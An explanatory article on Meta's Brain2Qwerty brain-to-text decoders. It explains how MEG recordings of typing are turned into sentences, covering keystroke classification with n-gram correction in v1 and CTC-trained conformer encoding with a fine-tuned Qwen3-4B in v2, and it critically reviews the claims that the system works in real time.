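# How Brain2Qwerty v2 turns magnetic brain recordings into sentences with a fine-tuned language model

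## The task: recovering a typed sentence from outside the skull

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a computer system that reconstructs the sentence a person is typing from the magnetic field around that person's head. It comes from Meta's FAIR research laboratory and partner institutions in France and Spain. Zhang, Levy and colleagues presented it on 29 June 2026 in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* as a step towards a communication aid for people who have lost the ability to speak or move after a brain injury.

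Some of these people can already produce whole sentences through electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. But Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, the paper on the first version of Brain2Qwerty, that the surgery risks haemorrhage and infection, and that implants are difficult to keep working over long periods. Brain2Qwerty needs no surgery. The volunteers physically typed on a keyboard, and the task was to work out what they had typed from recordings made outside the skull, not to read their thoughts in general.

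### What the scanner measures

When nerve cells in the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) are active, small electric currents flow through them and produce magnetic fields. The field of a single cell is far too small to detect from outside the head. But the cells that contribute most, the pyramidal cells, lie side by side and point the same way, so their fields add up when many are active together. According to *Noise Optimization of Basic Signal Component Extraction for Cryogenic and On-Scalp Magnetoencephalography*, researchers model the activity of 10,000 to 50,000 such cells as one small source of current, and the brain's magnetic field typically has a strength between 10 femtotesla and 1 picotesla. A picotesla is a millionth of a millionth of a tesla. The Earth's field, at about 50 microtesla, is some fifty million times stronger than the top of that range.

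Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records these fields. Conventional MEG sensors work only when superconducting, so they need cooling with liquid helium, and the insulation leaves about 18 millimetres between the sensors and the helmet's surface. This gap weakens the signal because a magnetic field fades with distance. The person sits or lies in a magnetically shielded room, which keeps out much of the interference from the surroundings but not interference from the person's own body. *Bridging neuroscience and AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting brain signals, lists movement, heartbeats and eye blinks among the sources of contamination in a recording.

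The signal is blurred as well as weak. Each sensor responds to many active patches of cortex at once, more strongly to the near ones, so the scanner records a few hundred overlapping mixtures. These mixtures don't uniquely determine their sources, because different arrangements of current inside the head can produce the same field outside it. Analysts get around this by adding assumptions about where the currents can be. Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, who run a public contest in decoding MEG, put the typical spatial precision at around 5 to 10 millimetres in *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026). That is coarse for typing, because the patches of cortex that control neighbouring fingers lie close together and overlap.

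MEG is good at tracking rapid changes in brain activity. The scanner that Lévy and colleagues used for the first version had 306 channels, each taking 1,000 readings per second. Of these, 102 measured the magnetic field itself and 204 measured how steeply it changed across space. Volunteers typed about 152 characters a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds, so each channel took roughly 400 readings between keystrokes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, is far slower. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), cites a well-known fMRI language study that captured one image every two seconds. At the volunteers' typing speed, each image would span about five keystrokes, and the blood response also lags behind the neurons' activity.

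Electroencephalography (EEG) is the closest relative of MEG and is much more common. It picks up the same neural currents, but through scalp electrodes that measure electrical potential. The skull conducts electricity poorly and smears these potentials on their way out, whereas magnetic fields, as *Paediatric magnetoencephalography and its role in neurodevelopmental disorders* explains, pass through bone relatively undisturbed. Boundaries between tissues of different conductivity still alter the currents that spread through the head, and these currents add to the field that MEG measures. MEG is most sensitive to currents that run parallel to the scalp, while EEG is most sensitive to currents that run towards or away from it.

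Lévy and colleagues compared MEG and EEG by testing how well a basic linear classifier could tell which hand had pressed a key. It was right at best 74% of the time with MEG and 64% with EEG. The comparison did not isolate the effect of using magnetic rather than electric signals, because the MEG scanner had 306 channels and the EEG cap had 64, and most volunteers took part in only one of the two. Still, anyone choosing equipment needs to know how the whole set-up performs, and the team recorded only MEG for the second version.

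Implanted electrodes largely avoid both problems because they sit right next to the cells. Microelectrode arrays can record hundreds to thousands of neurons at single-cell resolution. One speech implant that Yang and colleagues describe has 256 microelectrodes, and its hardware samples the voltage 30,000 times a second. But the body forms scar tissue around an implant, the scar impedes the current, and according to *Spatial richness of neural magnetic fields*, implants often fail within a few years. An implant also samples only the small area where the surgeon put it, while MEG covers the whole head. Mantegna and colleagues consider that coverage a distinct advantage for decoding the meaning of words, which involves most of the cortex. It probably matters less for typing, where the most useful signals come from a fairly small region.

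### The recordings, and why typing

Nine healthy volunteers each spent 10 hours in the scanner for the v2 study. Together they typed about 22,000 sentences, roughly 2,400 per person, or about one every 15 seconds of recording.

According to *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, The Decoder's news report on the paper, a volunteer heard a sentence, paused briefly, and then typed it without seeing the text on a screen. The system uses only the signals recorded during typing, so the decoder doesn't receive the brain's immediate response to the spoken sentence. Hiding the text also helps, because if letters appeared as the volunteer typed, the visual system would respond to them and the eyes would drift from left to right along the line. A decoder could then use those signals instead of the ones that produce the typing. Lévy and colleagues had already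 hidden the text in the first study, partly to keep eye movements from following the language.

The sentences were in English. *Text Without Typing*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, states this directly, and the decoded examples that The Decoder quotes are also in English. The volunteers for the first version typed in Spanish. Any difference between the two versions' published scores may therefore partly reflect the different languages, volunteers and sentences.

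Typing has two large advantages as a research task, even though a person who can type doesn't need a communication aid. The first is the brain signal it produces. Pressing a key takes a finger movement, and the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, shows different patterns of activity for different fingers and hands. The Decoder reports that the measurable activity in the v2 recordings comes mainly from this area. The first version's errors fit this account, because the wrong letters it produced tended to be close to the right key on the keyboard. A system that worked from the sound or meaning of words would be unlikely to confuse neighbouring keys in this way.

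The other advantage of typing is that the keyboard records each key and when it was pressed. Researchers need this record because training a decoder takes thousands of stretches of brain signal, each paired with the text it should yield. They can ask someone to say a sentence silently, but they cannot check whether the person did so, or when each word came. Listening experiments do come with an exact transcript, since the researchers choose the recording, but the person is taking in language rather than producing it. A communication aid has to capture language production, which typing involves.

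Ordinary keyboards contain metal and electronics that disturb MEG recordings. For the first version, the team used a special keyboard, replacing its standard springs with silver ones, and kept it 70 centimetres from the sensors.

It is disputed whether any of this carries over to patients. Mantegna and colleagues see no clear path at present from typing-based decoding to people who cannot move their fingers. Evidence from implants is slightly more encouraging. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded typing in two clinical-trial participants who only attempted the finger movements, after as few as 30 sentences of calibration. This shows that the motor cortex can still produce usable typing signals when the fingers no longer respond. But Jude and colleagues recorded those signals with electrodes inside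 the brain, and they may be too weak to detect from outside the head.

### How to score a decoded sentence

Researchers usually judge a decoded sentence by counting edits: how many units must one replace, remove or add, at the very least, to turn the decoded text into the correct one? For the character error rate (CER) the units are characters. Lévy and colleagues define it as

CER = (s + d + a) / n

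where s is the number of substitutions, d the number of deletions, a the number of additions, and n the number of characters in the sentence. The word error rate (WER) has the same form with whole words as units:

WER = (S + D + A) / N

where N is the number of words in the correct sentence. A word with one wrong letter counts as a wrong word, exactly like a word with no right letters at all.

That last point is enough to make the two measures disagree. Suppose that someone types "we need more bread today", which has five words and, with spaces, 24 characters. Two imaginary decoders produce the following:

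| Decoded text | Character edits | CER | Word edits | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wr need mpre bresd today | 3 | 3/24 = 12.5% | 3 | 3/5 = 60% |
| we need more soup today | 5 | 5/24 = 20.8% | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |

The first output has a better CER, and the second has a much better WER. The first has three slips to neighbouring keys, which most readers could correct. The second is clean English but has the wrong item on the shopping list, and a reader couldn't notice the error. Which output is preferable depends on what the reader can do with the text. This matters for v2 because its last stage is a language model that turns damaged text into fluent sentences.

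Neither rate measures meaning. If the second decoder had produced "we need more loaves today", the WER would again be 20%, although the message would hardly have changed. The v2 team therefore also reports a semantic error rate, which The Decoder describes as a measure of how far the meaning drifts from the target sentence. "Loaves" should have a lower semantic error than "soup".

Additions count as errors, so a decoder that produces far too much text can have a WER above 100%. Some accounts instead report word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026), the company's announcement of v2, gives a word accuracy of 61%, which corresponds to an average WER of 39%.

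### The machine-learning terms, and the system in outline

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a program feeds it examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. For the first stage of Brain2Qwerty v2, the input is a stretch of MEG signal and the right answer is a string of characters.

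An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something inside a network, such as a character, a word or a stretch of brain signal. Training adjusts these lists so that things that belong together have similar numbers. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) use embeddings to decode words that a person hears rather than types. Their network turns three seconds of MEG into an embedding, and a program then selects the word from a fixed vocabulary whose stored embedding is closest. Comparing the embeddings of two whole sentences is also a common way to measure how much their meanings differ.

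A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. The simplest kind, the n-gram model, relies on counts, such as how often "d" and "k" each followed "brea" in a large collection of text. The first Brain2Qwerty used an n-gram model. A large language model (LLM) uses a neural network with billions of weights and can take a whole sentence or many pages into account. It predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The LLM in v2 is Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with about four billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

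Fine-tuning means training an existing network a little further on examples of one particular job. It suits this problem because 22,000 sentences are far too few for a network to learn English from scratch. Qwen3-4B has already learned English from an enormous amount of text, so the brain recordings only have to adapt it to the kind of errors a brain decoder makes. The v2 team did this by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while keeping the original weights fixed.

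*Text Without Typing* describes a system with three stages. An encoder takes the MEG signal and produces character embeddings and a predicted string of characters, including spaces. The aligner, a plain neural network, converts the character embeddings, groups them into words at the predicted spaces, and averages each group into a single word embedding that resembles the one Qwen3 uses for the same word. The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then generates the sentence from the character string and the word embeddings. If all goes well, it turns "wr need mpre bresd today" and five word embeddings into "we need more bread today".

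## The first version: one keystroke at a time

The first version of Brain2Qwerty (v1) treated typing as a series of separate key presses. It took the time of each press from the keyboard log and predicted which key was pressed. Lévy and colleagues released their preprint in February 2025. The peer-reviewed paper, *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* by Levy, Zhang and colleagues, came out in *Nature Neuroscience* on 29 June 2026, the day Meta announced v2.

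### The typing experiment

The 35 volunteers were right-handed native Spanish speakers who came to the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in San Sebastián. To qualify, they had to type dictated words with at least 80% accuracy while a cardboard box hid the keyboard. Twenty wore the EEG cap and twenty sat in the MEG scanner; five did both. The team excluded one MEG volunteer because of a metallic implant, leaving 19. Each session yielded a little under an hour of recording. Three of the 19 came back for further sessions, according to *DECOMEG*, the public release of the data.

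In each trial, a screen showed a sentence of five to eight words, one word at a time, for about half a second per word. After a 1.5-second pause, the volunteer typed the sentence from memory, without accents or backspace. A small square in the middle of the screen turned slightly at every keystroke. This kept the volunteers' gaze in one spot, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*.

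The MEG volunteers typed about 5,100 sentences, or 193,000 characters, and the EEG volunteers about 4,000 sentences, or 146,000 characters. But there were only 128 different sentences, so each one occurs about 40 times in the MEG data, and a network could memorise them. To prevent this, Lévy and colleagues divided the data by sentence, using 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test, and kept sentences with similar wording in the same group. The test sentences were therefore new to the system, but there were only about 13 of them, so the main results come from many people typing very few sentences.

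### From a key press to 29 probabilities

The team first filtered the recordings to keep fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 cycles per second, and reduced them to 50 readings per second. They then cut out half a second of signal around each key press, from 200 milliseconds before it to 300 milliseconds after. For MEG, each window contains 7,650 numbers, with 25 readings from each of 306 channels. Including the time after the press makes sense because a simple classifier was best at telling the left hand from the right 40 milliseconds after the key went down.

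These windows overlap a lot, so the system has to pick out one finger movement from a stretch of signal that contains several. An average sentence had about 38 characters and took 5.7 seconds to type, so the presses came roughly 0.15 seconds apart and each window spans about three of them. Lévy and colleagues give the typing speed as 152 characters per minute, which fits these figures only if it counts the whole recording, including the time for reading and waiting.

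The first network is a convolutional module. A convolutional network slides small filters along a signal, so it can detect the same short pattern wherever it occurs. The team adapted this one from an earlier system for decoding speech that people hear. It processes a window in four steps:

1. A spatial attention layer combines the sensors, using weights that depend on where each sensor sits around the head.
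2. A subject-specific layer applies a different set of weights for each volunteer. Heads differ in shape, in their position in the helmet and in how the cortex folds, so the same finger movement produces a different pattern of readings in each person. This layer converts the patterns into a more common form, and the rest of the network can then learn from everyone's data at once.
3. Eight blocks of convolutional filters extract patterns over time. Some filters combine readings that lie further apart, which lets the network cover longer patterns.
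4. A last attention layer merges the time points into a single embedding of 2,048 numbers.

The result is one embedding per key press. At this point, the system has used no information from the rest of the sentence except what falls inside the half-second window.

The second network, a transformer, takes all the embeddings of a sentence and adjusts each one using the others. If the signal for the middle letter of a three-letter Spanish word is unclear, but the letters on either side look like "l" and "s", the word is probably "las" or "los". The transformer can learn this from the training sentences. For each key press, it outputs probabilities for 29 classes, namely the 26 letters, the space, one class for all digits and one for everything else.

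The team trained the two networks together. They have about 400 million weights in total, and training took around 12 hours on a single graphics processor. By default, the letter that the sentence called for counted as correct for each key press, even if the volunteer had hit a different key. This affects how to interpret the results on typing errors.

### How the n-gram model corrects the characters

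The transformer was trained on only about a hundred different sentences, which is very little Spanish. The third stage adds information from a much larger source, the Spanish Wikipedia. It is a 9-gram character model, built by counting sequences of up to nine characters.

To choose a character, the program combines the n-gram model's probability for it with the transformer's:

score(c) = log P<sub>network</sub>(c) + α × log P<sub>n-gram</sub>(c | preceding characters)

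Here c is a candidate character and α is the weight given to the n-gram model. Lévy and colleagues tried a range of values and chose α = 5.

One of their test sentences was "las teorias reducen los numeros" ("the theories reduce the numbers"). For one volunteer the transformer produced "redicen" instead of "reducen", and "i" is right next to "u" on the keyboard. Suppose that the program has reached "las teorias red" and has to choose the next letter. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation could look like this:

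| Candidate | Network | N-gram model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.69 + 5 × (−2.30) = −12.2 |
| u | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.92 + 5 × (−1.20) = −6.9 |
| e | 0.02 | 0.35 | −3.91 + 5 × (−1.05) = −9.2 |

The program picks "u", which has the highest combined score because it is the only letter that scores well with both the network and the n-gram model. The network alone would have given "i", and the n-gram model alone would have given "e", because "red" often continues as "redes" ("networks").

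A weight of 5 gives the n-gram model a lot of influence. In the example, the model makes "u" three times as probable as "i", and the weight turns this into a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. The network would have to assign "i" more than 243 times the probability of "u" for "i" to be chosen. This influence helps when the brain signal is poor, but it can also let a common spelling override good evidence for a rare one.

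Each choice also changes the context for the next one. If the program took only the best letter every time, one early mistake could spoil the rest of the word. It therefore uses beam search, keeping the 30 best partial sentences at each step and extending all of them. A version with "redi" might stay among the 30 for a letter or two, but few Spanish words continue "redi" with "cen", so its total score soon falls behind.

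Nine characters cover only a word or two, so the n-gram model can't check whether a whole sentence makes sense. For the volunteer with the median error rate, the system decoded the same test sentence as "las teorias exigen los hombros" ("the theories demand the shoulders"). Every word and every short stretch of letters is real Spanish, but "teorias" is no longer in the context when the program reaches "hombros".

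### How accurate it was, and what each stage added

The published error rates differ slightly from those in the preprint. Most are a little lower, but the worst MEG volunteer's is higher:

| | Preprint (2025) | Published paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, average CER | 32% | 29% |
| MEG, best volunteer | 19% | 18% |
| MEG, worst volunteer | 45% | 47% |
| EEG, average CER | 67% | 65% |
| Improvement over EEGNet with MEG | 2.25-fold | 2.5-fold |

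InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) presents the 29% and 65% as results of v2, but they belong to v1.

Error rates vary widely between volunteers. At a character error rate of 18%, the system reproduced several of the best volunteer's sentences perfectly. At 47%, the text is mostly unreadable. For the worst MEG volunteer, the system decoded the sentence about theories as "las rancias revisen los numerad".

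With EEG, even the best results made little sense. One of the better examples begins correctly with "la ciencia de la idea" but continues with "las mas de esos" where the volunteer had typed "rompe la vision". The results are still respectable for EEG. Lévy and colleagues cite an earlier EEG study that had a CER of 75.8% even though it had to distinguish only ten letters. In Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*, Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had no part in the Brain2Qwerty work, called it a real step in decoding, especially without surgery.

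EEGNet, the comparison in the last row of the table, is a small neural network that researchers often use for brain–computer interfaces. The team trained it on the same recordings. Brain2Qwerty's 2.5-fold improvement to 29% implies that EEGNet got about 72% of characters wrong with MEG. The gap was much smaller with EEG. *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*, an article on v1 in The Batch, gives a CER of 78% for EEGNet and 67% for Brain2Qwerty. A better network evidently helps much more when the recording contains more information.

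The comparison is somewhat unfair to EEGNet, which has no subject-specific layer. Lévy and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hurt its performance, because they trained it on all volunteers together. It also had no language model to correct its output.

The ablations, which measure how much worse the system gets when parts are removed, are more informative about the design. The team trained and tested the convolutional module alone, then with the transformer, and compared both with the full system, which also includes the n-gram model. With MEG, the convolutional module alone already beat EEGNet. Its error rate was 52% on correctly typed characters, which make up about 96% of the total. Adding the transformer reduced this to 38%. The full system reached 32% across all characters in the preprint. The transformer therefore lowered the error rate by roughly twice as much as the n-gram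 model, although it was trained on so few sentences.

The team also measured how often the system got the hand wrong, regardless of the letter. The transformer did not clearly reduce these errors. The convolutional module apparently already identified which hand had moved, and the sentence context helped narrow down the key.

Two sentences that Lévy and colleagues chose as examples show the text after each stage:

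| | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence shown | las teorias reducen los numeros | el beneficio supera los riesgos |
| Typed by the volunteer | las teorias reducen los numeros | el bemeficio supera los riesfos |
| Convolutional module | las tangpas re udnndl slindiis | el gefedisio suiera noa riestii |
| With the transformer | las geoolas redicen los numeios | el geneficon cupera los riesgoo |
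| With the n-gram model | las teorias reducen los numeros | el beneficio supera los riesgos |

The convolutional module's output is hardly readable beyond the first word. After the transformer, the first sentence has five wrong letters out of 31 characters, and a Spanish speaker could probably guess the rest. An n-gram model can repair errors like these because enough correct letters surround each wrong one. These examples are among the best results, and when the transformer's output is worse, the n-gram model has fewer correct letters to use.

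Familiar words were also easier to decode. Without the n-gram model, the CER was 17% for determiners such as "las" and "el", and 68% for words that did not occur in the training sentences. This gap may be partly because the unseen words were mostly rare, but it suggests that the transformer had learned particular words from the training set as well as general patterns of Spanish, and 128 sentences contain few words to learn. Rare letters were also harder to decode. The system did no better than chance on "z", "k" and "w", which each made up less than 0.1% of the characters. When the team retrained the networks on smaller portions of the data, the error rate rose steadily, which was a good reason to record far more data for v2.

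### What the errors reveal

Lévy and colleagues compared how often the system confused two keys with the distance between them. It confused keys more often the closer they were, a strong correlation (r = 0.73), which suggests that the signal comes from finger movements.

The researchers also found the keyboard's layout inside the network. A clustering program, which groups items by similarity without using labels, split the convolutional module's embeddings into two groups that exactly matched the left-hand and right-hand keys. With ten groups, the clusters still followed the keyboard's layout. Both analyses left out the n-gram model, so the Spanish spelling patterns it had learned can't have produced these groupings.

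Typing errors offer another test, because the finger movement doesn't match the intended letter. Volunteers mistyped 3.9% of characters, and 65% of sentences contained at least one error. With the transformer, the decoding error rate was 38% for correctly typed characters and 65% for mistyped ones, compared with 52% and 71% for the convolutional module alone. Lévy and colleagues conclude that decoding gets worse when the movement is wrong, but that the typing errors also suggest higher-level cognitive processes play a part.

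The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second. If the right answer for a mistyped character is the letter the volunteer should have typed, a system that followed the fingers perfectly would get every one of these characters wrong, so a motor account predicts some decline. But the convolutional module still produced the intended letter for about 29% of the mistyped characters, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common character. The signal may contain some trace of the intended letter. However, many slips land on a neighbouring key, and the movement towards it may resemble the correct one.

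A companion study of the same volunteers provides evidence that these recordings contain more than movement signals. According to Dolan, the team found signs of the brain preparing words, syllables and letters before the fingers pressed the keys. That doesn't establish how much Brain2Qwerty uses those signs.

The most striking example is a sentence that one volunteer typed as "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". The system decoded it perfectly as "el beneficio supera los riesgos" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Lévy and colleagues present this as a case of the language model correcting typing errors, and the model may well have helped. But each of the ten wrong letters is immediately to the left of the correct one on the keyboard, such as "k" for "l" or "u" for "i", and all of them belong to the right hand. The volunteer had probably placed that hand one key too far to the left and then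 typed more or less normally. If so, the finger movements were nearly right for the intended sentence, and the brain signals may have been a better guide to it than the typed text.

### Why v1 could not work on a continuous signal

Lévy and colleagues name two limits that prevent real-time use. One is that processing can start only after the user finishes typing the sentence, so no decoded text would appear before then. The transformer interprets each key press using all the others in the sentence, so the last word can affect its output for the first. The n-gram model works from left to right, but it depends on the transformer's output.

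The other limit is that v1 needs the time of each key press. These times locate the windows and also fix the number of characters, since the system assigns one character to each press and never has to determine whether a stretch of signal contains one letter, two or none. Jayalath and Parker Jones confirmed with artificial signals that the times alone do not explain v1's accuracy, but without them the program has no windows to classify. Someone who cannot press keys produces no such times, so a decoder for that person would have to find the characters in the continuous signal by itself.

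## Decoding characters without knowing when keys were pressed

The v2 encoder decodes characters from one continuous stretch of MEG signal, recorded while a volunteer typed a sentence, without being given the keystroke times.

One approach would be to add a detector that searches the signal for key presses, then have v1 classify a window around each press. Jayalath and Parker Jones point to a 2021 implant study that handled attempted speech this way, with a separate model to find the start and end of each word. But the classifier can't correct the detector's mistakes, so if the detector misses a press, the letter is lost, however clear the signal was. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced hand-crafted event detection with deep learning, so that a single network learns to locate and identify the characters together. This is harder, and The Decoder reports that it only became workable because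 the team had ten times more recordings per person than for v1, with far more varied sentences.

### What the encoder does to the signal

According to *Text Without Typing*, the encoder is a convolutional network followed by a conformer, a type of network that combines convolution with attention.

The convolutional network turns the sensor readings into embeddings, one for each short time step, or frame, whereas v1 produced one per key press. There are more frames than characters, so a single key press can affect several frames.

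A frame is hard to interpret alone because the signal is noisy and neighbouring key presses overlap in it, so the conformer adjusts each frame's embedding using the other frames. Researchers developed the conformer for speech recognition, which also involves finding letters or sounds in a continuous signal. According to *iPhoneme* (2026), a paper on brain-to-text communication for people with the paralysing disease ALS, the original conformer had word error rates of just 2.1% and 4.3% on a standard speech benchmark, without a language model.

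Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used a conformer to turn attempted speech into characters. Their signal came from electrodes in the brain of a man with ALS, so the sizes of their network don't carry over to v2, but the steps show how a conformer works. Each of their frames summarises 280 milliseconds of signal, and a new frame starts every 80 milliseconds. The frames pass through six blocks, each with four steps:

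1. A feed-forward layer transforms each frame's embedding separately.
2. Self-attention calculates how relevant every other frame is to the current one, and adds a weighted mixture of them to its embedding. Eight sets of weights run in parallel and can pick up different relationships.
3. Convolutional filters slide along the sequence, each covering 31 neighbouring frames, or about two and a half seconds.
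4. Another feed-forward layer transforms each frame separately again.

Attention and convolution suit different parts of the problem. Convolution can pick out finger movements, which should look similar wherever they occur in the sentence. Attention can connect an unclear letter in one step to a word from several seconds earlier, which may affect whether the letter is more likely to be "n" or "m".

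After the last block, a small network assigns a probability to every character for each frame. Without a language model, Khanday and colleagues' system had a CER of 23.8% on sentences that were not in its training data. Its most common errors were misplaced word boundaries. These errors could do more damage in v2 because its next stage uses the predicted spaces to group characters into words.

### Learning from a sentence with no timing labels

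Each training example for v1 paired a short window of signal with one letter. v2 instead trains on several seconds of signal paired with a whole sentence. If the signal has 100 frames and the sentence has 24 characters, the training data doesn't specify which frames belong to which character.

The standard solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a paper on decoding speech from the electrical activity of facial muscles, compares its system with v2 and reports that v2's conformer also uses CTC. This is consistent with *Text Without Typing*, which says the encoder learns by reducing the difference between its character sequence and the correct one.

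CTC adds one symbol to the alphabet, the blank, which means "no new character here". It is different from the space between words, which counts as an ordinary character. The encoder gives every frame a probability for each character and for the blank. Choosing one symbol per frame gives a path, and two rules turn a path into text:

1. Merge identical symbols that are next to each other.
2. Delete the blanks.

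With "–" for the blank, merging repeats turns the path "– w w – e e –" into "– w – e –", and removing the blanks leaves "we". Merging is necessary because one key press can fill several frames. A blank between two identical letters keeps them from being merged, so "n e – e d" gives "need", while "n e e d" gives "ned".

Many paths lead to the same text, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

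P(text | signal) = Σ<sub>π</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(π<sub>1</sub>) × p<sub>2</sub>(π<sub>2</sub>) × … × p<sub>T</sub>(π<sub>T</sub>)

The sum runs over every path π that collapses to the correct text. T is the number of frames, π<sub>t</sub> is the path's symbol in frame t, and p<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the encoder gives that symbol. Training minimises −log P, known as the CTC loss. *ALIGN* (2026), a paper on speech implants, calls this summing essential when a person produces no visible behaviour to show when each sound begins.

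Take the word "we", a signal of three frames, and an alphabet of only "w", "e" and the blank. Suppose that the encoder gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

There are 27 possible paths, and five of them collapse to "we":

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| w w e | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
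| w e e | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| w – e | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
| – w e | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |
| w e – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 0.519 |

The encoder thus gives "we" a probability of 51.9%, so the loss is −ln 0.519, or about 0.66. The next most probable texts are "e" at 20.0% and "w" at 14.1%.

To improve the encoder, the training program calculates each symbol's share of the total in each frame. In frame 1, paths with "w" contribute 0.456 of the 0.519, or 88%, and the path with a blank contributes the other 12%. No valid path starts with "e". Training pushes the encoder's probabilities towards these shares, so in frame 1 "w" should rise from 0.6 towards 0.88 and "e" should fall from 0.1 towards zero. In frame 3, the share of "e" is 93%. In frame 2, the shares are close, at 36% for "w", 31% for "e" and 32% for the blank.

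The encoder can learn where each letter lies in the signal from thousands of sentences, though not from one. The letter "w" appears in many words and positions, and these stretches of signal share the brain activity that goes with typing "w". If the encoder links the letter to that activity, it can improve its predictions for all these sentences at once, whereas a link to some other part of the signal would help with only a few of them.

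For real sentences, the program can't list every path. "We need more bread today" has more than 10<sup>34</sup> valid paths across 100 frames, so the program combines partial paths that have reached the same point in the text. In the example, the partial paths after frame 2 have a total probability of 0.27 at "w", 0.24 at the blank after "w", and 0.18 at "e". All of them can continue with "e" in frame 3, which gives (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.7 = 0.483. Those already at "e" can also continue with a blank, which adds 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036 and again brings the total to 0.519. For "We need more bread today", this method needs only about 4,900 running totals.

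### Getting text out of the encoder

Greedy decoding, the simplest way to read out the text, takes the most probable symbol in each frame and collapses the result. In the example, this gives "w – e", which becomes "we".

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable text. Suppose a signal has two frames, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks two blanks and outputs nothing, which has a probability of 0.36. The three paths that give "a" have a combined probability of 0.64. Prefix beam search addresses this by adding up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to each partial text. It is a form of beam search, which v1 also used, and *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes it as the standard decoding method for CTC.

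CTC networks also tend to overuse the blank. In speech recognition, according to the same paper, blanks dominate 70–90% of frames unless the training discourages it. *The Hidden Limitations of CTC in SOTA Brain-to-Text BCI Systems* describes each letter shrinking to a spike in a single frame. Once the network predicts that the surrounding frames are almost certainly blank, training hardly changes them. The position of a spike is therefore only a rough guide to when the person typed the letter.

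A bias towards blanks is risky when the signal is weak, because a faint letter can score lower than the blank and disappear from the text. When Madishetty reproduced an earlier muscle-based decoder, subtracting a fixed penalty from the blank's score cut the word error rate from 77.6% to 60.6% on 200 sentences, with no change to the network.

Another weakness of CTC is that it multiplies the probabilities of separate frames, so the symbol chosen in one frame doesn't influence the choice in another. If the signal fits "form" and "from" equally well, the encoder may give "o" and "r" equal probabilities in both middle positions, which makes "foom" and "frrm" as likely as the two real words. Attention reduces this problem, since each frame's embedding contains information about the rest of the signal, but doesn't remove it.

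*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a survey of speech brain–computer interfaces, gives this as a common reason for adding a language model. The survey also describes an alternative, the encoder–decoder model, which predicts each piece of text from the signal and the text it has already produced. This model's output is more coherent, but the model relies more on what it has learned about language, so it is harder to tell how much of the output came from the brain. The v2 design puts most of the language knowledge in a separate stage, so researchers can measure the encoder's accuracy before Qwen3 changes the text.

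### Asynchronous, causal and real-time decoding

Reports on v2 tend to confuse three properties of a decoder. A decoder is asynchronous if it receives no keystroke times. It is causal if each output depends only on the signal recorded up to that moment. It works in real time if it produces text while the person is using it, with a delay short enough to be useful.

None of these guarantees the others. A decoder can be asynchronous and still wait for the end of the sentence before it produces any output. It can also be causal without having run live. For example, Yang and colleagues list a speech implant system that generates sound in 10-millisecond steps using only past signal, but its developers tested it on stored recordings.

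The v2 results demonstrate asynchronous decoding. Meta goes further in its announcement, calling the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", and the paper's abstract describes the MEG recordings as "real-time". The Decoder writes that v2 removes an important obstacle to real-time use but has not achieved it yet. This account is more convincing, because neither the abstract nor Meta's post gives a figure for the delay or describes a volunteer seeing decoded text during a session.

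Meta may mean only that v2 could process a sentence as soon as the person finishes it, since it no longer needs the keyboard log. That is plausible, but a live system would also have to recognise when a sentence begins and ends. In the experiment, each trial had a known typing phase.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that v2 is causal either. Attention in a standard conformer covers the whole sentence, as it does in v1's transformer, and the language model works from the character string the encoder has produced for that sentence. Even with instant computation, such a system would show the first word only after the last key press.

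Engineers can restrict a conformer to past frames, but this would probably reduce accuracy. When Madishetty replaced a causal convolutional encoder with a conformer that used the whole sentence, the error rate for individual speech sounds fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. Some of that improvement may come from the conformer's design rather than its access to later signal, because both changed at once. Filters used to prepare the signal can also rely on future readings. Yang and colleagues point out that such filters are fine for stored recordings but have different delays from those of a causal communication system.

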